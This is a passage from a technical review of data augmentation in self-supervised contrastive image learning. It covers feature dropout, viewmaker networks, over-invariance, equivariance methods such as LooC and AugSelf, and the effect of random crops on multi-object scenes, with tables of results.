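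### Augmentations that sometimes destroy the label

The InfoMin proposition requires each view to keep everything the image reveals about the label. *Feature Dropout* (Tamkin, Glasgow and colleagues, 2023) argues that this is the wrong requirement for a general-purpose encoder. When an encoder will be used for several tasks, the label for one task may be a shortcut that keeps the encoder from learning the features another task needs. An augmentation that sometimes destroys this label could then help with the other tasks and still leave enough intact pairs to learn from.

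They point out that common practice already breaks the rule. Changing hue, for example, removes information that matters for identifying birds. If random greyscaling were meant to make models invariant to colour, converting every image to grey would achieve that directly, but people avoid this because many later tasks depend on colour.

In a controlled test, Tamkin and colleagues overlaid CIFAR-10 photographs with shapes, digits or letters, and mixed recordings of spoken digits with background noise. They trained SimCLR on each dataset and varied how often they removed the overlay. Removing it more often improved recognition of the photographs. Every dataset had a range of removal rates at which the encoder learned both the photograph and the overlay well.

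In these experiments the researchers knew which feature to remove. A *viewmaker network* has to find it. This network adds a perturbation to each image, and it trains to raise the contrastive loss while the encoder trains to lower it. A random input makes the perturbations vary, and a cap on their total size stops the network from erasing the image. The table compares it with SimCLR's usual augmentations, with accuracy in per cent:

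| Training images | Photograph, viewmaker | Photograph, SimCLR | Overlay, viewmaker | Overlay, SimCLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No overlay | 84.5 | 86.2 | | |
| With shapes | 79.8 | 76.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| With digits | 69.3 | 58.8 | 94.3 | 86.7 |
| With letters | 71.9 | 74.8 | 96.9 | 94.1 |

The viewmaker damaged the overlays by adding pixels to the digits and drawing letter-like marks over the letters. When the researchers augmented one image 1,200 times and gave the results to a separately trained classifier, it mostly gave the correct overlay either a low or a high probability, so the viewmaker was removing the overlay in some views and leaving it readable in others. Yet the encoder trained on these views recognised the overlays at least as well as the one trained on SimCLR's views.

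To test whether this damage is what helps, the researchers used a mask to block all perturbations in the area around the overlay, so that the viewmaker could no longer destroy it. Accuracy on the photographs fell from 79.8% to 26.0% with shapes, from 69.3% to 50.7% with digits and from 71.9% to 23.2% with letters. This is the paper's strongest evidence that the damage helps, although the mask also protected the part of the photograph around the overlay.

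The method also worked on photographs of faces with 40 labelled attributes, such as lipstick and blond hair. The average F1 score, which combines how many of the true cases a classifier finds with how often its positive predictions are right, was 0.509 with the viewmaker and 0.334 with SimCLR's augmentations. Adversarial views don't always work this well. *Meta-Learning and Synthetic Data for Automated Pretraining and Finetuning* (2025) trained a network to rotate, shear and scale crops for DINO, and found that rotating the crops differently could make the task too hard.

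### Why noise in one feature helps another

Tamkin and colleagues also analysed a linear model in which each of $K$ features has its own output. Feature $k$ lies along an unknown direction $\mu_k$, and its values in the two views have correlation $\alpha_k$. The encoder has a weight vector $\theta_k$ for each feature and learns the feature by turning $\theta_k$ towards $\mu_k$ or $-\mu_k$. If the angle between them is $\phi_k$, the best linear classifier for the sign of that feature has an error of $\phi_k/\pi$, which is chance level at a right angle and falls to zero as the angle does.

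The theorem compares one step of gradient descent with and without extra noise in a feature $k'$. After the noisy step, the expected angle for any other feature $k$ is smaller, provided that:

- the encoder has already learned something about $k'$;
- it hasn't yet learned $k$ well;
- the weights are small.

The reason is again the factor $1-p$. Noise in $k'$ makes the true partner harder to identify, so $p$ falls and the gradient that turns $\theta_k$ towards its feature grows. Every feature has its own output in this model, so the benefit can't come from freeing up outputs for other features. Xue and colleagues' first theorem, by contrast, depends on a shortage of outputs.

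The theorem covers only one step, so Tamkin and colleagues simulated longer training with one weak feature and 50 strong ones. Adding noise to all the strong features after 50 of 150 steps made the encoder learn the weak feature faster and only slightly impaired its learning of the others. The effect was smaller when they added noise to fewer features.

### When views should preserve the label

Destroying a feature in some views has a different effect from destroying it in every view. In the toy pictures, suppose that each view receives a freshly drawn colour with probability 0.2. The eigenvalue is then 0.64 for colour and 1 for shape, so an encoder with enough outputs still learns both. Recolouring every view would reduce the eigenvalue for colour to zero.

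Von Kügelgen and colleagues' theorem does not make this distinction, because it treats any feature that ever changes between views as style. The overlay experiments fit the graph account better, perhaps because real encoders have more outputs than they need.

For a single task known in advance, the rule that views should preserve the label still looks sound. Anything that competes with the label is then a nuisance, and the designer can remove it without affecting the label, as Meena and Seelamantula did by painting out blood vessels. The viewmaker results are consistent with this. On photographs without an overlay, SimCLR's augmentations gave higher accuracy than the viewmaker. On spoken digits alone, a standard augmentation that masks bands of time and frequency reached 97.0%, against 92.4% for the viewmaker. When the recordings also contained background noise and the encoder had to learn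 both, the viewmaker did better on the digits, with 71.3% against 64.6%.

A general-purpose encoder needs a weaker rule because different tasks can call for "dramatically different augmentations" (*Theoretical Foundations of Representation Learning using Unlabeled Data*, 2025). Any feature a later task might need should survive in many of the pairs, and the easiest features to learn should be missing from some. The right proportion depends on the data, and the dropout experiments found it by testing with labels.

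The weaker rule is wrong when the goal is to keep the encoder from learning a feature, such as a watermark or a sensitive attribute. If the augmentation removes a watermark from only some views, the encoder may still learn it well, as it did the overlaid digits. The augmentation has to remove the watermark every time to eliminate the reward for encoding it.

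## What a representation loses by becoming invariant

An augmentation does harm when it removes information that a later task needs, a problem this report calls *over-invariance*. Removing a watermark from every view is harmless if no later task needs the watermark. An encoder trained on randomly recoloured toy pictures is over-invariant for naming the colour. *What Should Not Be Contrastive in Contrastive Learning* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives two examples for photographs, telling red cars from yellow ones and detecting which way up a picture is.

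In real networks, invariance is a matter of degree. *In-Context Symmetries* (Gupta, Wang and colleagues, 2024) measures it by $H(A \mid Z)$, the uncertainty about the augmentation $A$ that remains once the representation $Z$ is known. If this equals $H(A)$, the representation contains no information about the augmentation and is fully invariant to it. If it is close to zero, the augmentation can be recovered almost exactly from the representation. In practice, researchers either compare an encoder's outputs before and after a transformation, or train a second model to predict the transformation from the output.

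### Two models with opposite strengths

Ericsson and Gouk (2021), in *Why Do Self-Supervised Models Transfer?*, trained three copies of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with the contrastive method MoCo v2, changing only the augmentations. The *spatial* model had crops and horizontal flips. The *appearance* model had colour jitter, greyscale and blur, and the *default* model had all five. They then transformed 1,000 validation photographs and computed the cosine similarity between the outputs for the original and the transformed version, where 1 means complete invariance:

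| Transformation | Untrained | Default | Spatial | Appearance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal flip | 0.56 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.63 |
| Rotation | 0.07 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.09 |
| Crop and resize | 0.03 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Greyscale | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.65 | 1.00 |
| Change of hue | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.99 |
| Change of brightness | 0.17 | 0.77 | 0.43 | 0.88 |

None of the models was trained on rotated images, but the spatial model is much more invariant to rotation than the others, so training for invariance to some transformations also produces invariance to related ones. The spatial model is also more sensitive to hue than an untrained network, which fits the colour histogram account of SimCLR. The default model lies between the two specialists in every row. Invariance to crops is weak in all the models, even though two of them were trained with crops in every pair.

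Some of this carries over to real changes in a scene. For photographs of the same object from different angles, the similarity was 0.88 with the spatial model and 0.64 with the appearance model. For photographs at different exposures, it was 0.69 with the spatial model and 0.96 with the appearance model. The exception was a spotlight moving around an object in dim surroundings, where the spatial model was more invariant, at 0.90 against 0.79. Such a spotlight hides parts of the object, which may be closer to cropping than to recolouring.

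Ericsson and Gouk also predicted properties of von Kügelgen and colleagues' rendered scenes from each representation. The object's colour was easier to predict from the spatial model ($R^2$ of 0.93, against 0.56), and so was the spotlight's colour (0.91, against 0.22). The object's rotation was easier to predict from the appearance model (around 0.8, against 0.65). Both models retained the object's position, which could be predicted with an $R^2$ of at least 0.84.

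### Which tasks gained and which lost

The next test used real tasks. The first three rows of this table give the fraction of images classified correctly, and the others give $R^2$ for locating points on a face or body. The last two columns are for representations that join the outputs of three networks end to end:

| Task | Default | Spatial | Appearance | One of each | Three default models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
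| CIFAR-10 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Objects (Caltech-101) | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Flowers | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Facial landmarks (300W) | 0.47 | 0.17 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| Facial landmarks (CelebA) | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Body pose | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.31 |

Over-invariance is clearest on 300W, where the default model does much worse than the appearance model, which was trained without crops or flips. The appearance model is the weakest of the three at recognising objects, so its lead on 300W can't come from better features in general.

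The flower results are harder to interpret. The appearance model does no better on them than an untrained network (0.21). It may have learned little, since colour distortion works poorly without cropping. Loss of colour seems a less likely explanation, because the default model was also trained with colour distortion and still beats the spatial model.

Lee and colleagues ran a cleaner test by varying only the strength of SimSiam's colour jitter. As the representation lost colour information, its accuracy on photographs of flowers and food fell.

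Joining one network of each kind gives good results on every task. The fair comparison is with three default models, whose combined output is equally long. On 300W the mixture does much better (0.65 against 0.52), but on CelebA nearly all the improvement comes from having three networks. The mixture lowers recognition accuracy by at most 0.02 and requires training and running three networks instead of one.

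### Why the loss is only partial

A minimal encoder, which keeps only what the views share, would do no better than chance at recovering a property that the augmentations randomise completely. Real encoders do better, partly because a small second network like SimCLR's, the *projection head*, separates the representation people use from the loss. Chen and colleagues trained classifiers to tell which transformation the program had applied, using either the representation before the head or the head's output. For the last three rows they had added rotation, noise and the Sobel filter to the augmentations during training. Accuracy, in per cent, was:

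| What to predict | Chance | Before the head | After the head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour or greyscale | 80 | 99.3 | 97.4 |
| Which of four rotations | 25 | 67.6 | 25.6 |
| Original or noisy | 50 | 99.5 | 59.6 |
| Original or Sobel-filtered | 50 | 96.6 | 56.3 |

Almost all information about rotation is gone after the head, but a classifier using the representation before the head predicts rotation correctly two times out of three. Chen and colleagues argue that training pushes the head's output towards invariance, and that the head can discard this information itself, which lets the encoder beneath keep more. Accuracy on ImageNet was also more than ten points higher before the head than after it. The first row shows that even the output used in the loss need not be fully invariant, since a classifier can still tell from it whether the view was grey.

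The projection head only partly protects information from being lost, because the loss doesn't reward the encoder for keeping it. Xiao and colleagues trained a linear classifier to recognise four orientations from MoCo's representation before the head. Adding rotations to MoCo's training augmentations lowered the classifier's accuracy from 61.1% to 43.3%. Chance is 25%, so the classifier lost about half its advantage over guessing. Accuracy on 100 ImageNet categories also fell, from 81.0% to 79.4%.

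They also tried rotating both views of an image by the same random angle. Encoding the shared angle would help match the views, but accuracy on rotation rose only to 45.5%. This may be another case of a shared feature that goes unlearned. Knowing the angle narrows the candidates by a factor of four at most, and the encoder has many other ways to find the matching view.

### A separate space for each augmentation

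To make the encoder keep what the augmentations change, Xiao and colleagues gave it several projection heads with different jobs. Their method, *leave-one-out contrastive learning* or LooC, has one head that should be invariant to everything and one further head for each augmentation it should preserve. With rotation and colour distortion, the program makes four views of every image:

1. a reference view;
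2. a view with its own random rotation and colours;
3. a view with the reference's rotation but new colours;
4. a view with the reference's colours but a new rotation.

The fully invariant head pairs the reference with view 2. The rotation head pairs it with view 3 and treats views 2 and 4 as additional negatives. All four images show the same object, so the rotation head can distinguish view 3 from views 2 and 4 only by its orientation. The colour head works the same way with view 4. Because all the heads take their input from one encoder, the encoder's representation has to contain both rotation and colour.

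The encoder trained with separate heads was more accurate than MoCo on iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of 1,010 species (44.0% against 36.2%), and on 200 species of birds (39.6% against 36.7%). It was less accurate on the hundred ImageNet categories (79.2% against 81.0%). Joining the outputs of the separate heads instead of using the encoder's representation raised accuracy to 81.2% on the ImageNet categories and 46.1% on iNaturalist.

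Some of the improvement comes from training on rotated images, which MoCo did not have in this comparison. In another experiment, Xiao and colleagues trained both methods with colour distortion, rotation and random changes of texture. MoCo reached 39.5% on iNaturalist and LooC reached 41.7%. On flowers, with five labelled examples per category, both reached 72.1%, so the extra augmentations seem to account for the whole gain on that dataset.

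Adding rotation to LooC also had mixed effects on robustness. The resulting model was more accurate than MoCo on objects photographed from unusual viewpoints (34.2% versus 29.2%), but less accurate on images with blur, noise and similar damage (42.7% versus 48.2%).

### Predicting how the views differ

Lee and colleagues' method, *AugSelf*, needs only the usual two views. A small extra network uses their representations to predict the difference between their augmentation settings, such as how far apart the crops are or how much more saturated one view is. The method adds the prediction error to the usual loss and discards the extra network after training.

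The toy pictures show why this preserves colour. If the program recolours each view at random, the two colours match half of the time. Predicting whether the colours match is easy if both representations contain colour, but impossible with better than 50% accuracy if they contain only shape. The agreement loss still favours an invariant output from the projection head, so the head has to remove colour while the encoder keeps it.

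This table compares AugSelf with LooC, with accuracy in per cent. The two groups of researchers got different baselines for birds and flowers, so only the changes within each half are comparable:

| Method | Views per image | ImageNet, 100 categories | Birds | Flowers, 5 examples each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo, run by Xiao and colleagues | 2 | 81.0 | 36.7 | 67.9 |
| LooC, colour | 3 | 81.1 | 40.1 | 68.2 |
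| LooC, rotation | 3 | 80.2 | 38.8 | 70.1 |
| LooC, both | 4 | 79.2 | 39.6 | 70.9 |
| MoCo, run by Lee and colleagues | 2 | 81.0 | 32.2 | 78.5 |
| MoCo with AugSelf | 2 | 82.4 | 37.0 | 81.7 |

AugSelf improved SimSiam and MoCo in 20 of 22 transfer tests. The largest gain was on flowers after training SimSiam on STL-10, from 59.2% to 72.2%. The two losses were on cars with SimSiam (48.2% to 47.5%) and on aircraft with MoCo (41.2% to 39.5%). The representation also kept more information about position, as the error in drawing a box around a bird fell from 0.00462 to 0.00335 with SimSiam.

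AugSelf also made rotation less harmful as an augmentation. When Lee and colleagues added random rotations to SimSiam, accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell by 4.7 points. When AugSelf also predicted the rotation, accuracy fell by only 0.4 points. But the method needs augmentations with numerical settings to predict, and a view from a generative model may have none.

AugSelf's results are less favourable with a newer architecture. In *Soft Equivariance Regularization for Invariant Self-Supervised Learning*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) added it to MoCo v3 on a vision transformer, and accuracy fell from 68.4% to 67.6% on ImageNet and from 68.4% to 65.0% on rendered 3D objects.

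### Equivariance

LooC and AugSelf make the representation sensitive to a transformation but don't specify how it should change. An *equivariant* representation changes in a predictable way. Dangovski, Jing and colleagues (2021), in *Equivariant Contrastive Learning*, define it by the condition

$$f(T_g(x)) = T'_g(f(x)) \quad\text{for every image } x$$

Here $T_g$ transforms the image and $T'_g$ is a fixed transformation of the output. Suppose an encoder represents a toy picture by two numbers, $\pm1$ for shape and $\pm1$ for colour. Swapping red and blue then flips the sign of the second number and leaves the first unchanged. Invariance is the special case in which $T'_g$ does nothing.

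Dangovski and colleagues encourage equivariance with an extra classification task. They rotate a view by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and train a small network to predict the rotation from the representation. The usual loss keeps the encoder invariant to the other augmentations. The extra task rewards sensitivity to rotation but does not guarantee exact equivariance.

The task also relies on photographs having a normal orientation. A single toy picture can't show whether the program swapped its colours, because red and blue are equally common in the original pictures. AugSelf avoids this problem by comparing two views.

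On CIFAR-10, linear evaluation with SimCLR gave these results:

| Treatment of rotation | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Not used | 92.0 |
| Representation invariant to it | 86.3 |
| Half invariant, half sensitive | 91.3 |
| Representation sensitive to it | 94.1 |

Whether invariance or sensitivity gives better features depends on the transformation. When Dangovski and colleagues combined cropping with one other transformation at a time, invariance worked better for horizontal flips and greyscale, while sensitivity worked better for vertical flips, inverted colours and images cut into four shuffled pieces. On ImageNet, predicting rotation improved SimCLR by 1.0 point after 100 passes through the data and by 0.6 after 800.

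Over-invariance can't fully explain these gains, because rotating an image doesn't change its label. A more likely explanation is that telling which way up an image is requires some knowledge of what it shows, such as where an animal's legs are. *Understanding the Role of Equivariance in Self-supervised Learning* (2024) gives some evidence for this by comparing ordinary networks with ones whose architecture is equivariant to rotation. With SimCLR's augmentations, the equivariant networks predicted the rotation of CIFAR-10 images better (92.0% against 83.3%), and their classification accuracy was 23.2% higher. But they also classified better under mild augmentations, where both kinds of network predicted rotation perfectly, so better rotation prediction isn't the whole explanation.

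Other methods model $T'_g$ more directly. *Soft Task-Aware Routing of Experts for Equivariant Representation Learning* (2025) describes a set-up in which a predictor receives the output for one view and the settings of the transformation, and has to predict the output for the transformed view. The total loss is a weighted sum of this prediction error and the ordinary agreement loss. The encoder can easily defeat the purpose of the prediction task by being invariant, a problem Gupta and colleagues ran into. The two outputs are then the same, so the predictor can ignore the settings and still be right.

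### Diseased leaves, medical scans and crystals

Colour matters for diagnosing plant diseases from photographs of leaves. In a test by Lee and colleagues, a classifier had to choose between five categories after seeing one example of each. AugSelf raised MoCo's accuracy from 65.7% to 71.8% and SimSiam's from 75.7% to 77.9%. The gains are consistent with colour distortion having removed some of the symptoms, but both methods also gained more than three points on a similar test with everyday images, so colour may account for only part of the improvement.

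Augmentation can remove more than colour from a medical image. A random crop can miss the tumour in a brain scan or the optic disc in a photograph of the retina. AugSelf would probably not solve this, because predicting the distance between two crops rewards the encoder for recording where they came from, not for recording a tumour that only one of them contains. The more direct solution is to choose crops that keep the relevant part in view, as Meena and Seelamantula did for the optic disc, but this requires knowing the task.

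Dangovski and colleagues' test outside photography concerned photonic crystals, materials with a repeating structure that controls how light moves through them. The task was to predict the density of states, a property used in designing such materials, from an image of one repeating unit. By the laws of physics, shifting or rotating the unit leaves this property unchanged. That seems an ideal case for invariance, but the relative error, in per cent, was lowest with sensitivity:

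| Dataset and transformation | SimCLR without it | Invariant to it | Sensitive to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centred shapes, shifted by half a unit | 0.987 | 0.999 | 0.974 |
| Mirror-symmetric patterns, rotated | 3.122 | 3.139 | 3.091 |

The differences are tiny, and for the centred shapes they are not much larger than the variation between training sets. Still, the results in both rows follow the same order as those for rotated photographs. Dangovski and colleagues deliberately chose transformations that disturb how the data normally look, by moving shapes off centre or breaking the mirror symmetry. So even when the answer doesn't depend on a transformation, the representation should not necessarily be invariant to it.

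### Invariance at different depths

SimCLR's projection head shows that a network can be nearly invariant at its output and still hold the discarded information one layer earlier. Zhang and Ma (2022), in *Rethinking the Augmentation Module in Contrastive Learning*, extended this idea to the whole encoder. They divided a ResNet into four stages and applied a contrastive loss at the end of each one. The first loss uses crops and colour jitter, the second adds greyscale, the third adds blur and the fourth adds flips. The method therefore directly encourages invariance to flips only in the deepest stage.

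Colour jitter is present from the first stage, so the order alone does not protect colour information. Zhang and Ma therefore also gave the projection head each view's jitter settings as input. The head can then correct for a known change of colour, so training puts less pressure on the encoder to remove colour information. To check this, they predicted the difference in jitter strength between views, a task with a chance accuracy of 10%. Accuracy from the encoder's representation was 25.0% without the extra input and 65.3% with it. Accuracy from the head's output was only 12.1%.

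With SimSiam on ImageNet, the two changes together gave these accuracies, in per cent:

| Test | SimSiam | With both changes |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 69.9 | 70.1 |
| Birds | 38.8 | 42.2 |
| Flowers | 89.9 | 92.3 |
| Species (iNaturalist) | 32.1 | 38.1 |
| Cars | 50.5 | 51.9 |

The full method takes more computation to train because it uses eight views per image instead of two. The extra losses alone don't explain its gain in accuracy. When every stage had the full set of augmentations, accuracy on a hundred-category version of ImageNet was 64.0%, almost the same as plain SimSiam's 63.9%. The full method reached 67.1%.

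Depth mattered especially for rotation. Adding rotation at the last stage lowered accuracy on the hundred ImageNet categories from 67.1% to 66.2% and raised accuracy on flowers from 83.6% to 84.7%. Adding it from the first stage onwards lowered ImageNet accuracy to 60.9%.

Lee, Kim and colleagues make a similar division. They keep the usual invariance loss on the final output and encourage equivariance at an earlier layer. A vision transformer cuts the image into small patches and keeps a vector for each one, so its earlier layers still have the layout of the image. If the image turns by 90 degrees, the grid of vectors should turn with it. The method rotates the grid from one view to match the other view, then compares the two grids patch by patch. It treats flips and changes of scale in the same way. Cropping can't be undone, so the method leaves part of each batch uncropped.

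The layer at which they applied the equivariance loss made a clear difference:

| Layer with the equivariance loss | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Equivariance to rotation at the output |
|---|---|---|
| None (MoCo v3) | 68.4 | 0.804 |
| 3 | 69.3 | 0.840 |
| 9 | 68.7 | 0.888 |
| 12 (final) | 68.2 | 0.924 |

The closer the equivariance loss is to the output, the more equivariant the output becomes and the worse it is for classification. Moving AugSelf's prediction task from the final layer to the third raised its ImageNet accuracy from 67.6% to 68.2%, still slightly below plain MoCo v3. The same move improved EquiMod, an earlier equivariant method, from 69.0% to 69.5%. Part of the gain at layer 3 does not come from equivariance, since accuracy was already 68.8% with the new batches and no equivariance loss.

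The method helped more on tasks where position matters. It improved object detection by 1.7 points of mean average precision, a standard score for finding and labelling objects, and raised accuracy on the rendered 3D objects from 68.4% to 70.2%.

A network can also become more invariant and more equivariant at the same time. *SEIS* (2026) measured both properties layer by layer in networks trained to classify images, with and without random geometric distortions. In the deepest layer, the distortions raised the invariance score from about 0.28 to 0.41 and the equivariance score from about 0.45 to 0.62. In networks trained without labels, Ericsson and Gouk found a trade-off between invariance to spatial changes and invariance to changes of appearance, which is different from a trade-off between invariance and equivariance. Sensitivity and invariance to the same transformation compete most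 directly when they have to share one layer.

### Choosing the invariance after training

All these methods fix what the representation is sensitive to before anybody uses it, whereas Gupta and colleagues' ContextSSL leaves the choice until later. Its encoder feeds into a transformer that also receives a *context*, a series of examples, each with an image, the settings of a transformation and the transformed image. In training, both rotation and colour may change between the two images, but the settings describe only one of these changes. If they describe rotation, the model can predict how the rotation should change the output but can't predict the new colour, so it does best by following rotation and ignoring colour.

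Two shortcuts got in the way. The model could recognise a partner by the context they had in common, so Gupta and colleagues hid a random 90% of the earlier examples. It could also ignore the settings and become invariant to everything, which they prevented with an additional task of predicting the transformation. On rendered objects, one trained model gave these $R^2$ values for predicting the two properties:

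| Model and context | Rotation | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 0.51 | 0.15 |
| ContextSSL, no context | 0.73 | 0.91 |
| ContextSSL, 126 rotation examples | 0.74 | 0.05 |
| ContextSSL, 126 colour examples | 0.34 | 0.99 |

Switching from one row to another requires no retraining. The model is less accurate than SimCLR at classifying the objects, at 80.4% compared with 85.3%. Much of that gap seems to come from the transformer, since SimCLR with the same transformer and full context reached 81.0%. On CIFAR-10, where the transformations were cropping and blur, the model's accuracy differed from SimCLR's by only 0.6 points.

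ContextSSL users no longer have to accept one fixed set of invariances, but their choices are still limited by the transformations used in training. The context can switch sensitivity to rotation on or off because the training data included rotated objects and their recorded angles. If a later task needed control over another property, such as texture, the training transformations would have had to include it.

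## Random crops and the assumption of one object per image

Nearly every set of augmentations for photographs includes cropping, but what two crops have in common depends on the photograph. If it shows a single dog in the middle, most crops contain part of the dog. If it shows a living room, one crop may contain a couch and the other a refrigerator, and training then rewards the encoder for giving both the same output. Purushwalkam and Gupta (2020) give this example in *Demystifying Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning* and argue that contrastive methods work as well as they do largely because they train on ImageNet, whose photographs usually show one object near the centre.

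To see the problem, suppose that each toy picture instead contains two shapes side by side in one shared colour, and that each view shows only one of them, chosen by a separate coin flip. If the two shapes are independent, the correlation between the shapes in the two views is 0.5, which is the eigenvalue for shape in HaoChen and colleagues' graph. But if every picture contains one square and one circle, the two views show the same shape only half of the time, so the eigenvalue is zero and training gives no reward for telling squares from circles. Colour has an eigenvalue of 1 in both cases. So objects that always appear together are the hardest to tell apart, while properties of the whole scene are easy to learn.

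### Invariance to occlusion and viewpoint

Cropping cuts off parts of an object, much as an obstacle in front of it would, but it never shows the object from a new angle. Purushwalkam and Gupta therefore expected contrastive encoders to be invariant to occlusion but less so to viewpoint. To test this, they collected sets of images that differ mainly in one respect, such as video frames in which more or less of an object is hidden, or photographs of an object on a turntable. They scored each encoder as follows:

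1. For each output coordinate, set a threshold that it exceeds on a small share of all images, equal to the share that belong to one class.
2. Measure how often the coordinate exceeds the threshold on the varied images of that class.
3. Average over the ten most consistent coordinates for the class, and then over all classes.

A score of 100 means these coordinates respond to every image of their class despite the variation. The table compares networks trained on ImageNet. PIRL is a contrastive method that also cuts crops into a three-by-three grid.

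| What varies | Supervised | MoCo v2 | PIRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 80.9 | 84.2 | 84.5 |
| Viewpoint | 89.5 | 85.2 | 85.8 |
| Direction of the light | 94.6 | 90.3 | 87.7 |
| Colour of the light | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.7 |
| Which object of the category | 66.1 | 62.5 | 53.0 |
| Object and viewpoint | 70.2 | 67.4 | 57.0 |

The contrastive methods beat the supervised network only on occlusion. Their lower scores across different objects of the same category are expected, because training treats photographs of two different chairs as negatives and pushes their representations apart. The score is also higher for coordinates that distinguish one class from the others, so some of the supervised network's lead may come from better recognition rather than greater invariance.

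### Whole scenes and single objects

To test the effect of the training images, Purushwalkam and Gupta used COCO, a collection of 118,000 everyday scenes with about seven labelled objects each. They trained one MoCo v2 model on the whole scenes, another on 118,000 single objects cut out of those scenes, and a third on a tenth of ImageNet. They tested each model with linear classifiers that recognised categories in Pascal VOC, a benchmark of everyday photographs, from either whole images or single objects cut out of them. The Pascal scores are mean average precision, which is 100 if, for every category, all the images containing it rank above all the others.

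| Training images | Pascal, whole images | Pascal, single objects | ImageNet accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO scenes | 64.4 | 71.9 | 33.6 |
| COCO objects | 59.6 | 75.3 | 34.2 |
| ImageNet, one tenth | 62.3 | 73.9 | 38.5 |

Training on scenes gives the best result on whole images and the worst on single objects. Purushwalkam and Gupta attribute this to the co-occurrence of objects in scenes. If couches and televisions usually appear together, an encoder that can't tell them apart can still do well on whole images, but not when each object appears alone.

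A simpler explanation is that each model does best on images that resemble its training data. To rule this out, the two COCO models were tested on whole Pascal images that contained either a table or a chair but not both. The model trained on single objects still did better, by 74.9 to 73.6. The difference is in the predicted direction, but it is small and comes from one pair of categories.

### Positive pairs from video

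Video shows the same object from different angles without any hand-designed augmentation. Purushwalkam and Gupta trained MoCo v2 on 118,000 video frames in three ways. The first used ordinary pairs from a single frame, and the second paired two frames of the same video. For the third, they also divided the frames into regions, tracked each region through the video by matching its features, and added a loss that paired the region with its later appearance.

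| Positive pairs | Viewpoint invariance | Pascal, single objects | ImageNet accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One frame | 81.6 | 70.9 | 30.3 |
| Two frames | 83.9 | 72.2 | 29.3 |
| Two frames, with tracked regions | 85.0 | 75.9 | 36.5 |

The model trained with tracked regions was about as invariant to viewpoint as MoCo v2 trained on all of ImageNet, which has ten times as many images. Pairing two frames produced most of the gain in viewpoint invariance but slightly lowered ImageNet accuracy. Recognition improved greatly only with tracked regions, which suggests that keeping both views on one object mattered more than taking them from different times.

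### Why MoCo also works on scenes

Van Gansbeke, Vandenhende and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Contrastive Methods for Unsupervised Learning of Visual Representations*, reached the opposite conclusion. They trained MoCo v2 on 118,000 images each from ImageNet, COCO and OpenImages, whose photographs contain about eight objects on average. They tested the models by linear evaluation and by *fine-tuning*, in which the whole network continues to train on the labelled task:

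| Test | ImageNet | COCO | OpenImages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, CIFAR-10 | 83.1 | 77.4 | 74.0 |
| Linear, breeds of pets | 68.9 | 62.6 | 59.3 |
| Linear, kinds of place | 45.0 | 47.3 | 46.6 |
| Linear, Pascal | 75.8 | 80.9 | 75.9 |
| Fine-tuned, detecting objects (Pascal) | 53.0 | 53.0 | 53.1 |
| Fine-tuned, outlining objects (Pascal) | 68.9 | 69.1 | 67.9 |
| Fine-tuned, outlining objects indoors | 37.7 | 39.3 | 38.4 |

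In linear evaluation, training on ImageNet was better for images of single objects, and training on COCO was better for scenes. After fine-tuning, the models trained on scenes did about as well as the one trained on ImageNet, or slightly better.

The two groups' results agree more than their conclusions do. Purushwalkam and Gupta also found that training on COCO scenes worked better than training on ImageNet for whole Pascal images and worse for single objects. They base their case on frozen encoders, whereas Van Gansbeke and colleagues put more weight on fine-tuning, where labels can teach the network to separate couches from refrigerators even if the original training did not. Van Gansbeke and colleagues also didn't repeat the comparison between COCO scenes and objects cut out of them, which tests more directly how much training on scenes hurts the representation.

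They also point out that the default crops seldom miss each other, and a short calculation confirms this. MoCo v2 draws the area of each crop uniformly between 20% and 100% of the image. Two square crops of a square image can be disjoint only if their sides add up to no more than the side of the image, so neither can cover more than about 31% of it. Fewer than one pair in a hundred is small enough, and most of those will overlap anyway. (Oblong images and crops leave a little more room.)

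When Van Gansbeke and colleagues forced the crops to overlap less, the loss rose but performance on later tasks hardly changed. They suggest that even separate parts of a photograph share the camera angle, the colours and other useful information. This makes the couch and the refrigerator a rarer case than the original argument implies. It can't explain why the two groups disagree, because both used the same range of crop sizes. Overlap also doesn't remove the problem completely, since two overlapping crops can each contain objects the other lacks.

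### Choosing crops by object

*Object-aware Cropping for Self-Supervised Learning* (Mishra, Shah and colleagues, 2021) selected 212,753 OpenImages photographs that each contain objects of at least two categories, with about twelve objects per image. In linear evaluation on these images, MoCo v2 reached a mean average precision of 49.8, compared with 66.3 for supervised training. Changing the minimum crop size did not close the gap. The score was 26.5 when every crop covered at least 80% of the image, peaked at 49.8 when the minimum was 20%, and fell to 43.1 when it was 5%.

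They then used an unsupervised method to propose boxes that might contain objects. For each image, the program picks one box, makes a slightly enlarged copy of it, and takes a random crop from each. The two views therefore usually share an object and some of its surroundings. This raised the score from 49.8 to 58.6, about halving the gap to supervised training. On ImageNet, the same change raised accuracy only from 67.5% to 68.0%, which is good evidence that random crops are a problem for scenes in particular.

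The enlarged box's contribution is less clear, because Mishra and colleagues give two very different scores, 45.3 and 58.9, for crops taken only from hand-drawn boxes. Object-aware crops also help less after fine-tuning. When Mishra and colleagues trained MoCo v2 on COCO and then fine-tuned it for object detection, these crops raised its score from 38.2 to 39.7. Even with ordinary crops, MoCo v2 detected objects in Pascal better after training on their multi-object images than on ImageNet (54.7 against 50.7), which supports Van Gansbeke and colleagues.

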